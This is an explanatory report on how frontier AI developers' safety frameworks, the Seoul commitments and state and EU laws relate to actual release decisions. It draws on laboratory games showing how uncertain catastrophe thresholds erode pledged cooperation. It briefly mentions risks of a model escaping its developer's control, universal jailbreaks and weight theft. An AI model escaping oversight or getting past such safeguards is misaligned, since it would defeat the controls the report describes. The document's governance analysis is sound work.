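# The gap between agreed catastrophe-risk thresholds and frontier AI developers' deployment decisions

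## What frontier AI developers have agreed to

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 the leading developers have published policies that name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and describe what they will do if a model acquires them. In May 2024 sixteen companies jointly promised to publish such policies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. California and the European Union have since written parts of this promise into law, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

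AI developers still do most of the risk assessment for their own models. A developer tests its model, decides how worrying the results are, and decides whether to release the model. An outsider judging whether a release was acceptable therefore has to start from what the developer had agreed to beforehand.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments on May 21, 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. Besides the large American companies, the signatories included Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed in February 2025, bringing the number of signatories to twenty.

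The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sets out the main commitments. Each company would publish a safety framework stating when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable" and explaining how it planned to keep its models from reaching that point. In the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

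*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraph IV, the most important for a release, commits a company to continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the residual risk (what remains after mitigation) would stay below its thresholds, and to stop if no mitigation can achieve that.

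The promise to stop is strict, but each company mostly decides what triggers it. Each signatory writes its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It can define them by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, as long as it is possible to assess whether the model has breached them. The company makes that assessment itself, though it should consider outside evaluators' results where appropriate. It must explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. It can change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

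The commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. In the same press release, Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it. Not every signatory published a policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared twelve published policies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It leaves out eight of the twenty signatories, including IBM, Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai.

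### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve of these documents against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It describes the ideal core of a framework as an if-then rule. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of control has to reach a matching level, and a developer that cannot achieve that control should pause.

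Most developers write the "if" in their if-then commitments as a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the framework requires safeguards or a halt. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's wording for its "High" level in cybersecurity, which a model can reach by being able to automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well defended targets.

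A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity. Aviation regulators set one for the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, an example cited in the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers fund. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers a template for AI in which the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage may not rise by more than a fixed number of percentage points.

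The arithmetic behind such a limit is simple to write down. For each route of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm per success (h):

Expected harm = N × P × h

The model's contribution is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs 10 million dollars, so the expected harm is 100 million dollars a year. A new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 percent. Expected harm is now 300 million dollars a year, of which the model adds 200 million. If the developer had set its limit at 150 million dollars of added harm a year, this model would exceed it.

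Whether a model exceeds a risk threshold also depends on how the developer releases it, even if its capabilities stay the same. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that equals 1 when anyone can use the model through a public interface and is below 1 when only vetted customers can. The factor may exceed 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, because users can then copy the model and remove its protections.

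Risk thresholds are hard to quantify. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber inputs as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a figure for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers reliable risk estimates hard to produce. Capability thresholds are easier to test, which largely explains why developers prefer them, but they are only a proxy for risk. The two kinds of threshold can also give different results for the same model. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by additional expected harm at severe scale, so a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google's threshold.

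Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. They include filtering out answers about making nerve agents, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, restricting who has access and protecting the weights from theft. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's other controls.

Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally or internally. External deployment is use by customers or the public, which began for Claude Opus 4 when Anthropic released it in May 2025. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, for example when engineers have an unreleased model write code for its successor. Internal use can also cause harm, for example if the model escapes the developer's control before any customer has used it. A company that holds back a release may therefore still be deploying the model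 internally.

### A framework at work: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 illustrates fairly clearly the sequence a framework should produce. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts much of it.

1. **Evaluation.** Anthropic tested the model for dangerous abilities and published the results in a 123-page system card, the report that developers issue alongside a model. Among other things it found substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a bioweapon.
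2. **Classification.** Anthropic compared those results with its capability thresholds. It did not conclude that the model had crossed the relevant one. It decided that it could no longer rule this out, and as a precaution treated the model as if it had.
3. **Safeguards.** That classification called for a stricter set of protections, which Anthropic names AI Safety Level 3. They include defences against universal jailbreaks (techniques that get a model past its refusals on almost any topic) and against theft of the weights.
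4. **Release decision.** With these in place, Anthropic judged the remaining risk acceptable and put the model on sale.

Under the if-then rule, protections must be in place before release, so if they had not been ready, the developer should have delayed the model's release. The second step also shows that a framework needs a way to handle inconclusive tests. Google had built in a different one, an "early warning" level below the threshold. When it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it reported that the model had passed this level for cyberattacks. Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the threshold, and said it had sped up its work on mitigations in anticipation.

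Newman and colleagues point out that in both releases the developers had chosen the thresholds and also decided what the results meant. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set and oversee the thresholds, much as regulators do for food and medicines.

### What the law now requires

California has gone furthest towards making a company's own framework binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

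Such a company must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to cover how the company sets and assesses its thresholds, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews its assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The statute uses "deploy" only for giving a model to third parties, but it covers internal use separately. Every three months by default, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. With each new external release, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

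The risks in question are catastrophic ones, and SB 53 puts numbers on the term. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to take one of a few forms:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
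- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Information does not count towards the risk if people can already find it elsewhere in much the same form. Other AI models do not qualify as "elsewhere", so a developer cannot use this exception for information that is otherwise available only from a rival's model.

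Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A larger limit is that the law contains no thresholds of its own and no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. Developers therefore take on more legal risk by writing demanding frameworks than by writing vague ones, which leave them little to comply with. In September 2026 California added two laws that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

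New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought its duties were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage as California's law, and lets the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended law covers the largest companies using the same revenue test as California's, and cuts their maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.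 Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The European Union regulates the models more directly. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. California's cutoff is ten times as high. One way for providers to show that they comply is to sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), whose signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, the Act set this power to begin on August 2, 2026. By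 comparison, a single maximum fine in California equals about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company under SB 53's full duties, and a much smaller share for the largest companies.

### Two gaps

Between the goal that the companies endorsed in Seoul and the release of an actual model, things can go wrong in two places.

The goal-to-pledge gap is the difference between what the shared goal requires and what the parties individually promise. The Seoul text commits every signatory to stop if it cannot keep a risk below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues, citing METR's comparison, report that only nine of the twelve published policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. A company whose policy lacks such a condition could follow that policy and still break the Seoul commitment.

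The pledge-to-conduct gap is the difference between what a party promised and what it did. For example, a developer's framework might require protection against theft of the model's weights before release, and the developer might release the model without it. SB 53 penalizes this kind of gap. The law does much less to limit the goal-to-pledge gap, because the developer decides how much to promise.

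Both gaps can exist even when everyone accepts the goal. Every signatory accepted in Seoul that some risks would be intolerable, and many have repeated it since. But parties can sincerely share a goal and still make each decision as if it did not bind them. Groups have done this in laboratory games played for real money. The question is whether AI developers also do it when a finished model is ready for release, and if so, why.

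## Experiments in which groups agree on a goal and then miss it

In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments accepted a scientific view that the rise in global temperature should stay below 2 degrees Celsius, but they then pledged emission cuts that were almost certain to be too small to meet that limit. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked why countries would agree on a goal that reduces the risk of catastrophe and then "act as if they were blind to this risk". Their answer is that nobody knows exactly where the catastrophe begins. They tested this in a laboratory game with real money. The players were students, so applying the results to AI developers is an inference.

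### The game

Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into forty groups of ten. The instructions described only poker chips and a joint project, and did not mention climate change.

Each player had 20 chips and could give any number of them to the project. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each to give, and the other ten cost 1 euro each. Players kept the money for the chips they did not give. Each of the ten players received 5 cents for every chip the group gave. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost 15 euros, which represented the catastrophe. Each player also had 20 euros in reserve so that nobody could lose their own money.

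In climate terms, the cheap chips represent ordinary emission cuts and the expensive chips represent costly removal of carbon dioxide from the air. A group that gives all its cheap chips reaches a total of 100, so some players have to give expensive chips to pass a higher threshold.

Before giving anything, each player proposed a total for the group to contribute and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone knew that neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. After seeing them all, the players chose their actual contributions simultaneously and anonymously. They had five practice rounds, each with different partners, and then played once for money.

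There were four versions of the game, with ten groups playing each:

- **Known threshold.** The group needed 150 chips, and the loss was 15 euros per player.
- **Uncertain loss.** The group needed 150 chips, but the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros. This is impact uncertainty: the players know where the catastrophe lies but not how bad it is.
- **Uncertain threshold.** The loss was 15 euros, but the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. This is threshold uncertainty.
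- **Both uncertain.** The loss and the threshold both varied over these ranges.

A computerised spinning wheel picked the uncertain values after the players had contributed. They had tried the wheel beforehand, which gave them a feel for the probabilities.

### What the groups promised and what they gave

The figures for proposals, pledges and contributions are group averages, and each pledge total is ten times the average individual pledge.

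| | Known threshold | Uncertain loss | Uncertain threshold | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 150 | 150 | 100–200 | 100–200 |
| Loss per player (euros) | 15 | 10–20 | 15 | 10–20 |
| Proposed total | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Pledged total | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Contributed total | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Players who gave less than they pledged | 2% | 2% | 82% | 75% |
| Groups that ruled out catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

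When players knew the threshold, most proposed that their group contribute exactly 150 chips, and the most common individual contribution was 15, an equal share. Eight of the ten groups avoided catastrophe. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than they had pledged. In the version where the size of the loss was uncertain, all ten groups reached the threshold.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Only one group in ten gave enough to lower the probability of catastrophe, and only to 93 percent. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three groups lowered the probability, to 91, 86 and 80 percent. The spin of the wheel then resulted in catastrophe for all four of these groups, so every group that faced an uncertain threshold suffered the loss.

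Groups with an uncertain threshold pledged less than their goal required and then gave less than they had pledged. The same two gaps can open between a shared goal and a release. Each group needed 200 chips to be certain of safety. On average, the groups pledged 158 and gave 77, so pledges fell 42 chips short of the goal and contributions fell 81 short of the pledges. Some of the shortfall had already appeared in the proposals, since only 29 percent of players proposed 200. In a questionnaire after the game, many said they had wanted to name a realistic target, or one that would encourage the others to contribute.

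The questionnaire also shows that pledges served a different purpose in each version. With a known threshold, 71 percent of players said they used their pledge mainly to signal what they intended to give or to build trust. With an uncertain threshold, 66 percent said they used it mainly to get others to contribute. But two-thirds of the players had little or no trust that the others would give what they had pledged. When they explained their own contributions, a third said that the chips were cheap or that they had looked for a compromise between their own interest and the group's. Another 30 percent cited resignation or distrust, and 24 percent wanted to maximise their own payoff.

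### Were the players blind to the risk?

Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that the players gave too little because they misjudged the danger. Before the wheel turned, the players estimated where the threshold would fall. Their average answers were 151 and 153 chips in the two versions with an uncertain threshold, very close to the true midpoint of 150. In earlier experiments, by contrast, people who shared a resource of unknown size had tended to overestimate it and take too much.

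The players' willingness to take risks does not explain the result either. In each version, between 58 and 65 percent of players were risk-averse according to the questionnaire, and they contributed no more or less than the others. Most players with an uncertain threshold had little or no wish afterward that they had contributed a different amount, and most did not feel betrayed. The groups acted as if they were unaware of the risk, although their members were aware of it. The explanation must be what each player stood to gain.

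### Why breaking the pledge pays

Suppose the ten players have promised just enough chips to guarantee safety, and nine keep their word. If the tenth holds back one expensive chip, that player saves 1 euro but gives up the 5 cents the chip would have paid back, a net gain of 95 cents.

When the threshold is known, a player who holds back one chip leaves the group one chip short and loses 15 euros to gain 95 cents. Making the size of the loss uncertain hardly changes this, because even the smallest possible loss is 10 euros.

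With an uncertain threshold, one missing chip causes the catastrophe only if the threshold happens to fall in the last small stretch that the chip would have covered. If the range of possible thresholds is W chips wide and all values are equally likely, the probability of this is 1/W. The expected cost to the player is 15/W euros. Holding back the chip pays if

0.95 > 15 / W, which means W > 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8

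Barrett and Dannenberg call this value the dividing line. For three widths, the calculation comes out as follows:

- **10 chips wide (145 to 155).** Holding back one chip adds 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, at an expected cost of 1.50 euros. The player ends up 55 cents worse off and has good reason to keep the promise.
- **20 chips wide (140 to 160).** The added probability is 5 points, which costs 75 cents. The player comes out 20 cents ahead.
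- **100 chips wide (100 to 200).** The added probability is 1 point, which costs 15 cents. The player comes out 80 cents ahead, and the same holds for each further dear chip.

The group still loses overall. In the widest range, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves 1 euro but costs the ten players a total of 2 euros, made up of 50 cents in forgone payments and 1.50 euros in expected losses.

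In the 100-to-200 game, each player leaves with 30 euros if all ten give all their chips. A player who keeps the ten expensive chips while the others give everything can expect 38 euros. But if all ten do this, the group contributes only its 100 cheap chips, the bottom of the range, so catastrophe is certain and each leaves with 20 euros. Each player then loses money even by giving cheap chips, since they cost 10 cents, return 5 to the giver and no longer offer any protection. If everyone stops giving, each leaves with 16 euros.

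This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. When the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, or the players know the threshold exactly, the same rules produce a coordination game, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the others do. The group can still fail, because a player with 20 chips cannot reach a threshold of 150 alone and has no reason to try if nobody else gives. Pledges help here by assuring each player that the others will contribute. In a related 2008 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, groups that could not communicate often missed a threshold they knew.

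The model predicts the direction correctly but underestimates the amounts. It predicts that players who face a wide range will contribute nothing, but they gave 77 chips on average. The most common contributions were 10 chips, from 36 percent of players, and zero, from 30 percent. People evidently contributed something when it was cheap and mostly stopped when it became expensive.

### Testing the dividing line

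The calculation predicts that groups will mostly cooperate when the threshold is known only to lie between 145 and 155, and fail when it is known only to lie between 140 and 160, although the two situations look almost the same. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with five versions of the game and 500 students. They reused the 2012 experiment's results for the known threshold and the widest range, so 300 of the students were new.

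The second column of this table shows the net amount a player gains or loses by holding back one expensive chip when everyone else cooperates fully.

| Threshold | Gain from holding back (euros) | Pledged total | Contributed total | Players who gave at least their pledge | Groups that ruled out catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −14.05 | 147 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | −0.55 | 151 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
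| 140–160 | +0.20 | 151 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | +0.45 | 154 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | +0.80 | 158 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

As the model predicts, contributions dropped between the 145-to-155 and 140-to-160 versions, by about 36 chips on average, although the average pledge stayed the same. None of the ten groups in the 140-to-160 version reduced the probability of catastrophe at all. The highest-contributing group gave 139 chips, one below the bottom of the range.

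The 145-to-155 result was mixed. Four groups made themselves completely safe, while the other six had between a 30 and an 80 percent chance of escaping. Part of the difficulty may have been that safety required 155 chips, which ten players cannot split equally in whole chips, so some had to give more than others without any way to agree on who. These six groups still gave almost enough, as one would expect from people who want to cooperate but cannot quite coordinate.

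The model also does not explain why cooperation kept falling beyond the dividing line. It predicts zero contributions in all three of the wider ranges, but contributions were significantly lower in the widest range than in the two intermediate ones, and the share of players who kept their pledges dropped from 55 to 18 percent. Wider uncertainty seems to reduce cooperation gradually as well as making it collapse at a particular point.

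In earlier experiments, only large increases in the range had an effect, and moderate ones made no significant difference. Those studies typically used five players, didn't let them communicate and had the same people play every range over several rounds. The evidence for the abrupt break therefore comes mainly from the Magdeburg design, which had ten groups in each version.

### An uncertain threshold compared with none

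Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, tested whether talking about a threshold is useful even when it is too uncertain to hold a group to its goal. They added a version of the game with no threshold and no catastrophe. Players still received 5 cents for every chip anyone gave, so the group did best if everyone gave their ten cheap chips, but each player did best by giving nothing. This too is a prisoners' dilemma, and the model predicts zero contributions, just as it does for a threshold between 100 and 200.

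Groups with no threshold gave 49 chips on average, while groups with an uncertain threshold gave 77. Knowing that a catastrophe lay somewhere ahead therefore raised contributions by more than half. A quarter of the players with an uncertain threshold gave at least some of their expensive chips, but only 2% gave all of them.

More players broke their pledges in the groups that gave more. With no threshold, 33 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged, compared with 18 percent when the threshold for catastrophe was uncertain. The uncertain threshold led players to pledge about 16 chips each instead of 11. Their contributions also rose, but remained far below their pledges. Judging groups by how well they kept their pledges would therefore rank those with an uncertain threshold below those with none, even though they contributed more to the common goal.

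The extra contributions had some value, since every chip paid 5 cents to everyone, but they did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe. In climate terms, governments that fear a tipping point may cut emissions somewhat more than they otherwise would and still cross it.

### When a warning narrows the range

In the Magdeburg games the uncertainty stayed the same throughout, but in reality people may learn more as they approach a threshold. Climate scientists, for example, look for early-warning signals that a system such as an ice sheet is close to tipping. The dividing line suggests that such a signal could keep cooperation from failing if it narrowed the range of uncertainty enough.

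Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people from the University of Western Australia campus, who played in groups of six over ten rounds instead of one. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round into a common account. If the account ended below the threshold, every player lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Players made non-binding proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6, and after every round they could see what each of the others had paid.

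Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Ten of these thirty received no further information. Before round 6, another ten unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to between $84 and $156, and the last ten learned that it had narrowed to between $108 and $132.

| | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
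| Known threshold ($120) | $119 | 90% |
| Uncertain throughout ($0–$240) | $101 | 42% |
| Wide warning ($84–$156) | $109 | 38% |
| Narrow warning ($108–$132) | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning did not help. After the narrow warning, groups paid in significantly more in the second half of the game than groups that received no warning, and their contributions were again in line with their pledges. The increase in their chance of safety, from 42 to 61 percent, was not statistically significant. It could be random variation, or the experiment, with ten groups in each condition, could have been too small to detect a real effect of this size.

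Even among the ten groups with a narrow warning, only two reached $132 ($22 per player), the total that would have ruled out catastrophe. The groups tended to aim for $120 ($20 per player), the middle of the range, which left an even chance of catastrophe. In Hurlstone and colleagues' model, self-interested players would stop at about $125, and the groups' average was almost identical.

### How well the result replicates

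The basic finding has held up in other games. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) added communication and an uncertain threshold to Milinski and colleagues' ten-round, six-player game. Hurlstone's team later built on this version. All the groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was. When it was uncertain, the average chance of success was about 42 percent, the same figure that the Australian team found a decade later. Dannenberg also worked on the Magdeburg experiments, but the Australian team was independent of her.

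However, an uncertain threshold reduced the chance of success to nearly zero in the Magdeburg game but only to about 42 percent in the longer one. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty does less harm when people play repeatedly. The ranges of possible thresholds probably also explain part of the difference. In the Magdeburg game, the first 99 chips gave no protection because the threshold could not be below 100. In the longer game, the range began at zero, so every dollar lowered the risk.

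How much the 42 percent reveals about cooperation also depends on what full cooperation would have achieved. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a perfectly cooperative group of risk-neutral players, facing a threshold between $0 and $240, would contribute about $107 and accept a 56 percent chance of catastrophe, because contributing more would cost the group more than the added safety was worth. The actual groups contributed $101, which is not significantly different. They therefore ran a high risk of catastrophe without doing much worse than a fully cooperative group would have done. In the Magdeburg game, by contrast, full cooperation meant removing the risk entirely, and the groups fell far short of that. A missed threshold is evidence of failed cooperation only if reaching it was worth the cost to the group.

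The effects are weaker outside the laboratory. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research and notes that uncertainty about thresholds had only modest effects on cooperation in field experiments where people could communicate.

### What the games leave out

The stakes were small. In the 100-to-200 game, the difference between full cooperation and none was 14 euros per player. People might take more care over a real catastrophe, and the model implies that they should. The dividing line is the loss divided by the net saving from holding back one unit. If the loss were 150 euros instead of 15 and the chips cost the same, the line would move from 15.8 chips to about 158, and players would no longer gain by cheating when the range was 100 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at 15 euros in every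 version that had a threshold, so they did not test whether a larger loss makes people take more care.

The outcome of these games depends on how the harm to a party that holds back compares with what it saves, which is probably the most important reservation about applying them elsewhere. The games do not show that uncertainty always prevents cooperation, or that any particular percentage of uncertainty is safe. Separate evidence would be needed to show whether AI developers face similar incentives.

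The Magdeburg groups also played only once and faced a single possible loss at the end. Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, simulated a game in which losses could occur in any round, or at a moment the players could not predict. In most of these conditions, strategies that contributed early did better than waiting. Waiting worked only when players knew when the danger would come and could eliminate it by contributing. The results come from computer simulations of evolving strategies, mostly in pairs, so they don't show how people would behave. But they suggest that the threat of repeated, smaller disasters may encourage cooperation in a way that one final catastrophe does not.

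In another respect the students had an easier task than most real decision-makers, because they knew that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 and that every value was equally likely. In a working-paper summary of their study, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg and colleagues report that groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values. Groups coped better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. The evidence on unknown probabilities is mixed, though, because Janssen and colleagues cite one study in which they made matters worse and another that found no significant effect.

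Janssen and colleagues tested greater uncertainty with a game about a settlement on Mars, in which the players did not know what kinds of disaster could occur. Groups of five students divided their effort between maintaining the shared settlement and collecting points for themselves, and could chat freely throughout. Groups that communicated more survived more often, as did groups whose members cared more about other people's payoffs. The content of the messages did not explain the difference in survival.

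Players in Magdeburg could communicate only by exchanging two numbers. They were identified by letters from A to J, did not know who their partners were, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. In the earlier research that Barrett and Dannenberg review, communication increased cooperation most when small groups met face to face and could extract promises that people felt morally bound to keep. It also helped when combined with punishment. The collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg observed therefore concerns anonymous promises without enforcement, which is why they recommend treaties that include penalties.

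## Working out what a developer promised

In the Magdeburg games a pledge was a number of chips, which anyone could compare with the number the player gave. A safety framework is harder to compare with a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each run to 21 pages and mix firm requirements with plans, examples and exceptions. A reader first has to reduce them to conditions that a given decision either met or failed to meet. Six questions do most of this work:

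1. Which version was in force on the day of the decision?
2. What triggers the clause?
3. What must the developer then do, and by when?
4. Does the clause cover internal deployment and further training, or only external deployment?
5. Who decides whether the model has reached the trigger and whether the safeguards are good enough?
6. Which exceptions allow the developer to do less?

The version matters because developers revise these documents often. Anthropic (2026) lists the date and changes for each version on its policy updates page. Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, was the ninth version and the fifth since February of that year. A model released on May 20, 2026 falls under version 3.2, but one released a week later falls under version 3.3, which has a different threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

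Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 15, 2025. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it, so an assessment of any later decision has to start by checking whether a new version had taken effect. Anterola and colleagues, working in July 2026, used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 2025.

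A company may also set out its commitments in more than one document. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the laws in California and the EU. It described the Preparedness Framework as the continuing foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A release could therefore break a company's best-known policy without breaking the document it wrote for the regulator. In November 2026 OpenAI added *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards in research, internal deployment and external deployment. Such accounts help in interpreting a framework's clauses, but a company can change its practices without revising its framework.

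Some policies contain no duty to stop, so the search ends at the third question. Of the twelve policies METR compared, only nine committed the company to stop deploying a model if a dangerous capability emerges before adequate safeguards are ready, and eight committed it to halt development in that case. Nine had capability thresholds, nine specified how often to evaluate models, and all twelve had some mechanism of accountability. METR made its count in December 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force, so the figures do not reflect Anthropic's later changes. They also record only whether a clause exists, whereas the nonprofit SaferAI tries to score how strong the policies are.

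### OpenAI's cyber levels, worked through

The table below shows what version 2 requires of OpenAI when a model reaches either of its two cyber levels. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation | With tools but no human help, the model develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or it plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
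| Further training | Security controls at the High standard | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls at a Critical standard, and have sufficient safeguards during development |
| Internal deployment | Safeguards against misalignment at the High standard, if the deployment is large-scale | As for further training |
| External deployment | Safeguards against misuse at the High standard | Only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

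Misalignment here means that the model itself does harm nobody asked for. Misuse means that a person uses it to do harm.

Suppose a model has reached High but not Critical, and OpenAI has the required security controls but has not finished either kind of safeguard. OpenAI can continue training the model. It can probably also let a dozen researchers try it, since the cyber clause requires misalignment safeguards only when internal use is large-scale, a term the framework does not define. It cannot have thousands of employees use the model as a coding agent, or sell access to it. If the same model had reached Critical, OpenAI would also have to stop training it, unless OpenAI had already specified the stricter standards.

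Read literally, the Critical row requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* a Critical standard. Other passages mostly fix this by also requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. But Version 2 contains no Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The trigger is also less definite than the table suggests. OpenAI's staff compile test results into a report, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges the evidence as a whole. OpenAI promises to start work on the safeguards even if a model only appears likely to cross a threshold. Its duty to protect Critical models during development also covers models that it forecasts will become Critical. Version 2 has no separate rule for cases where OpenAI can neither confirm nor rule out that a model has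 reached a level. That case arose on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

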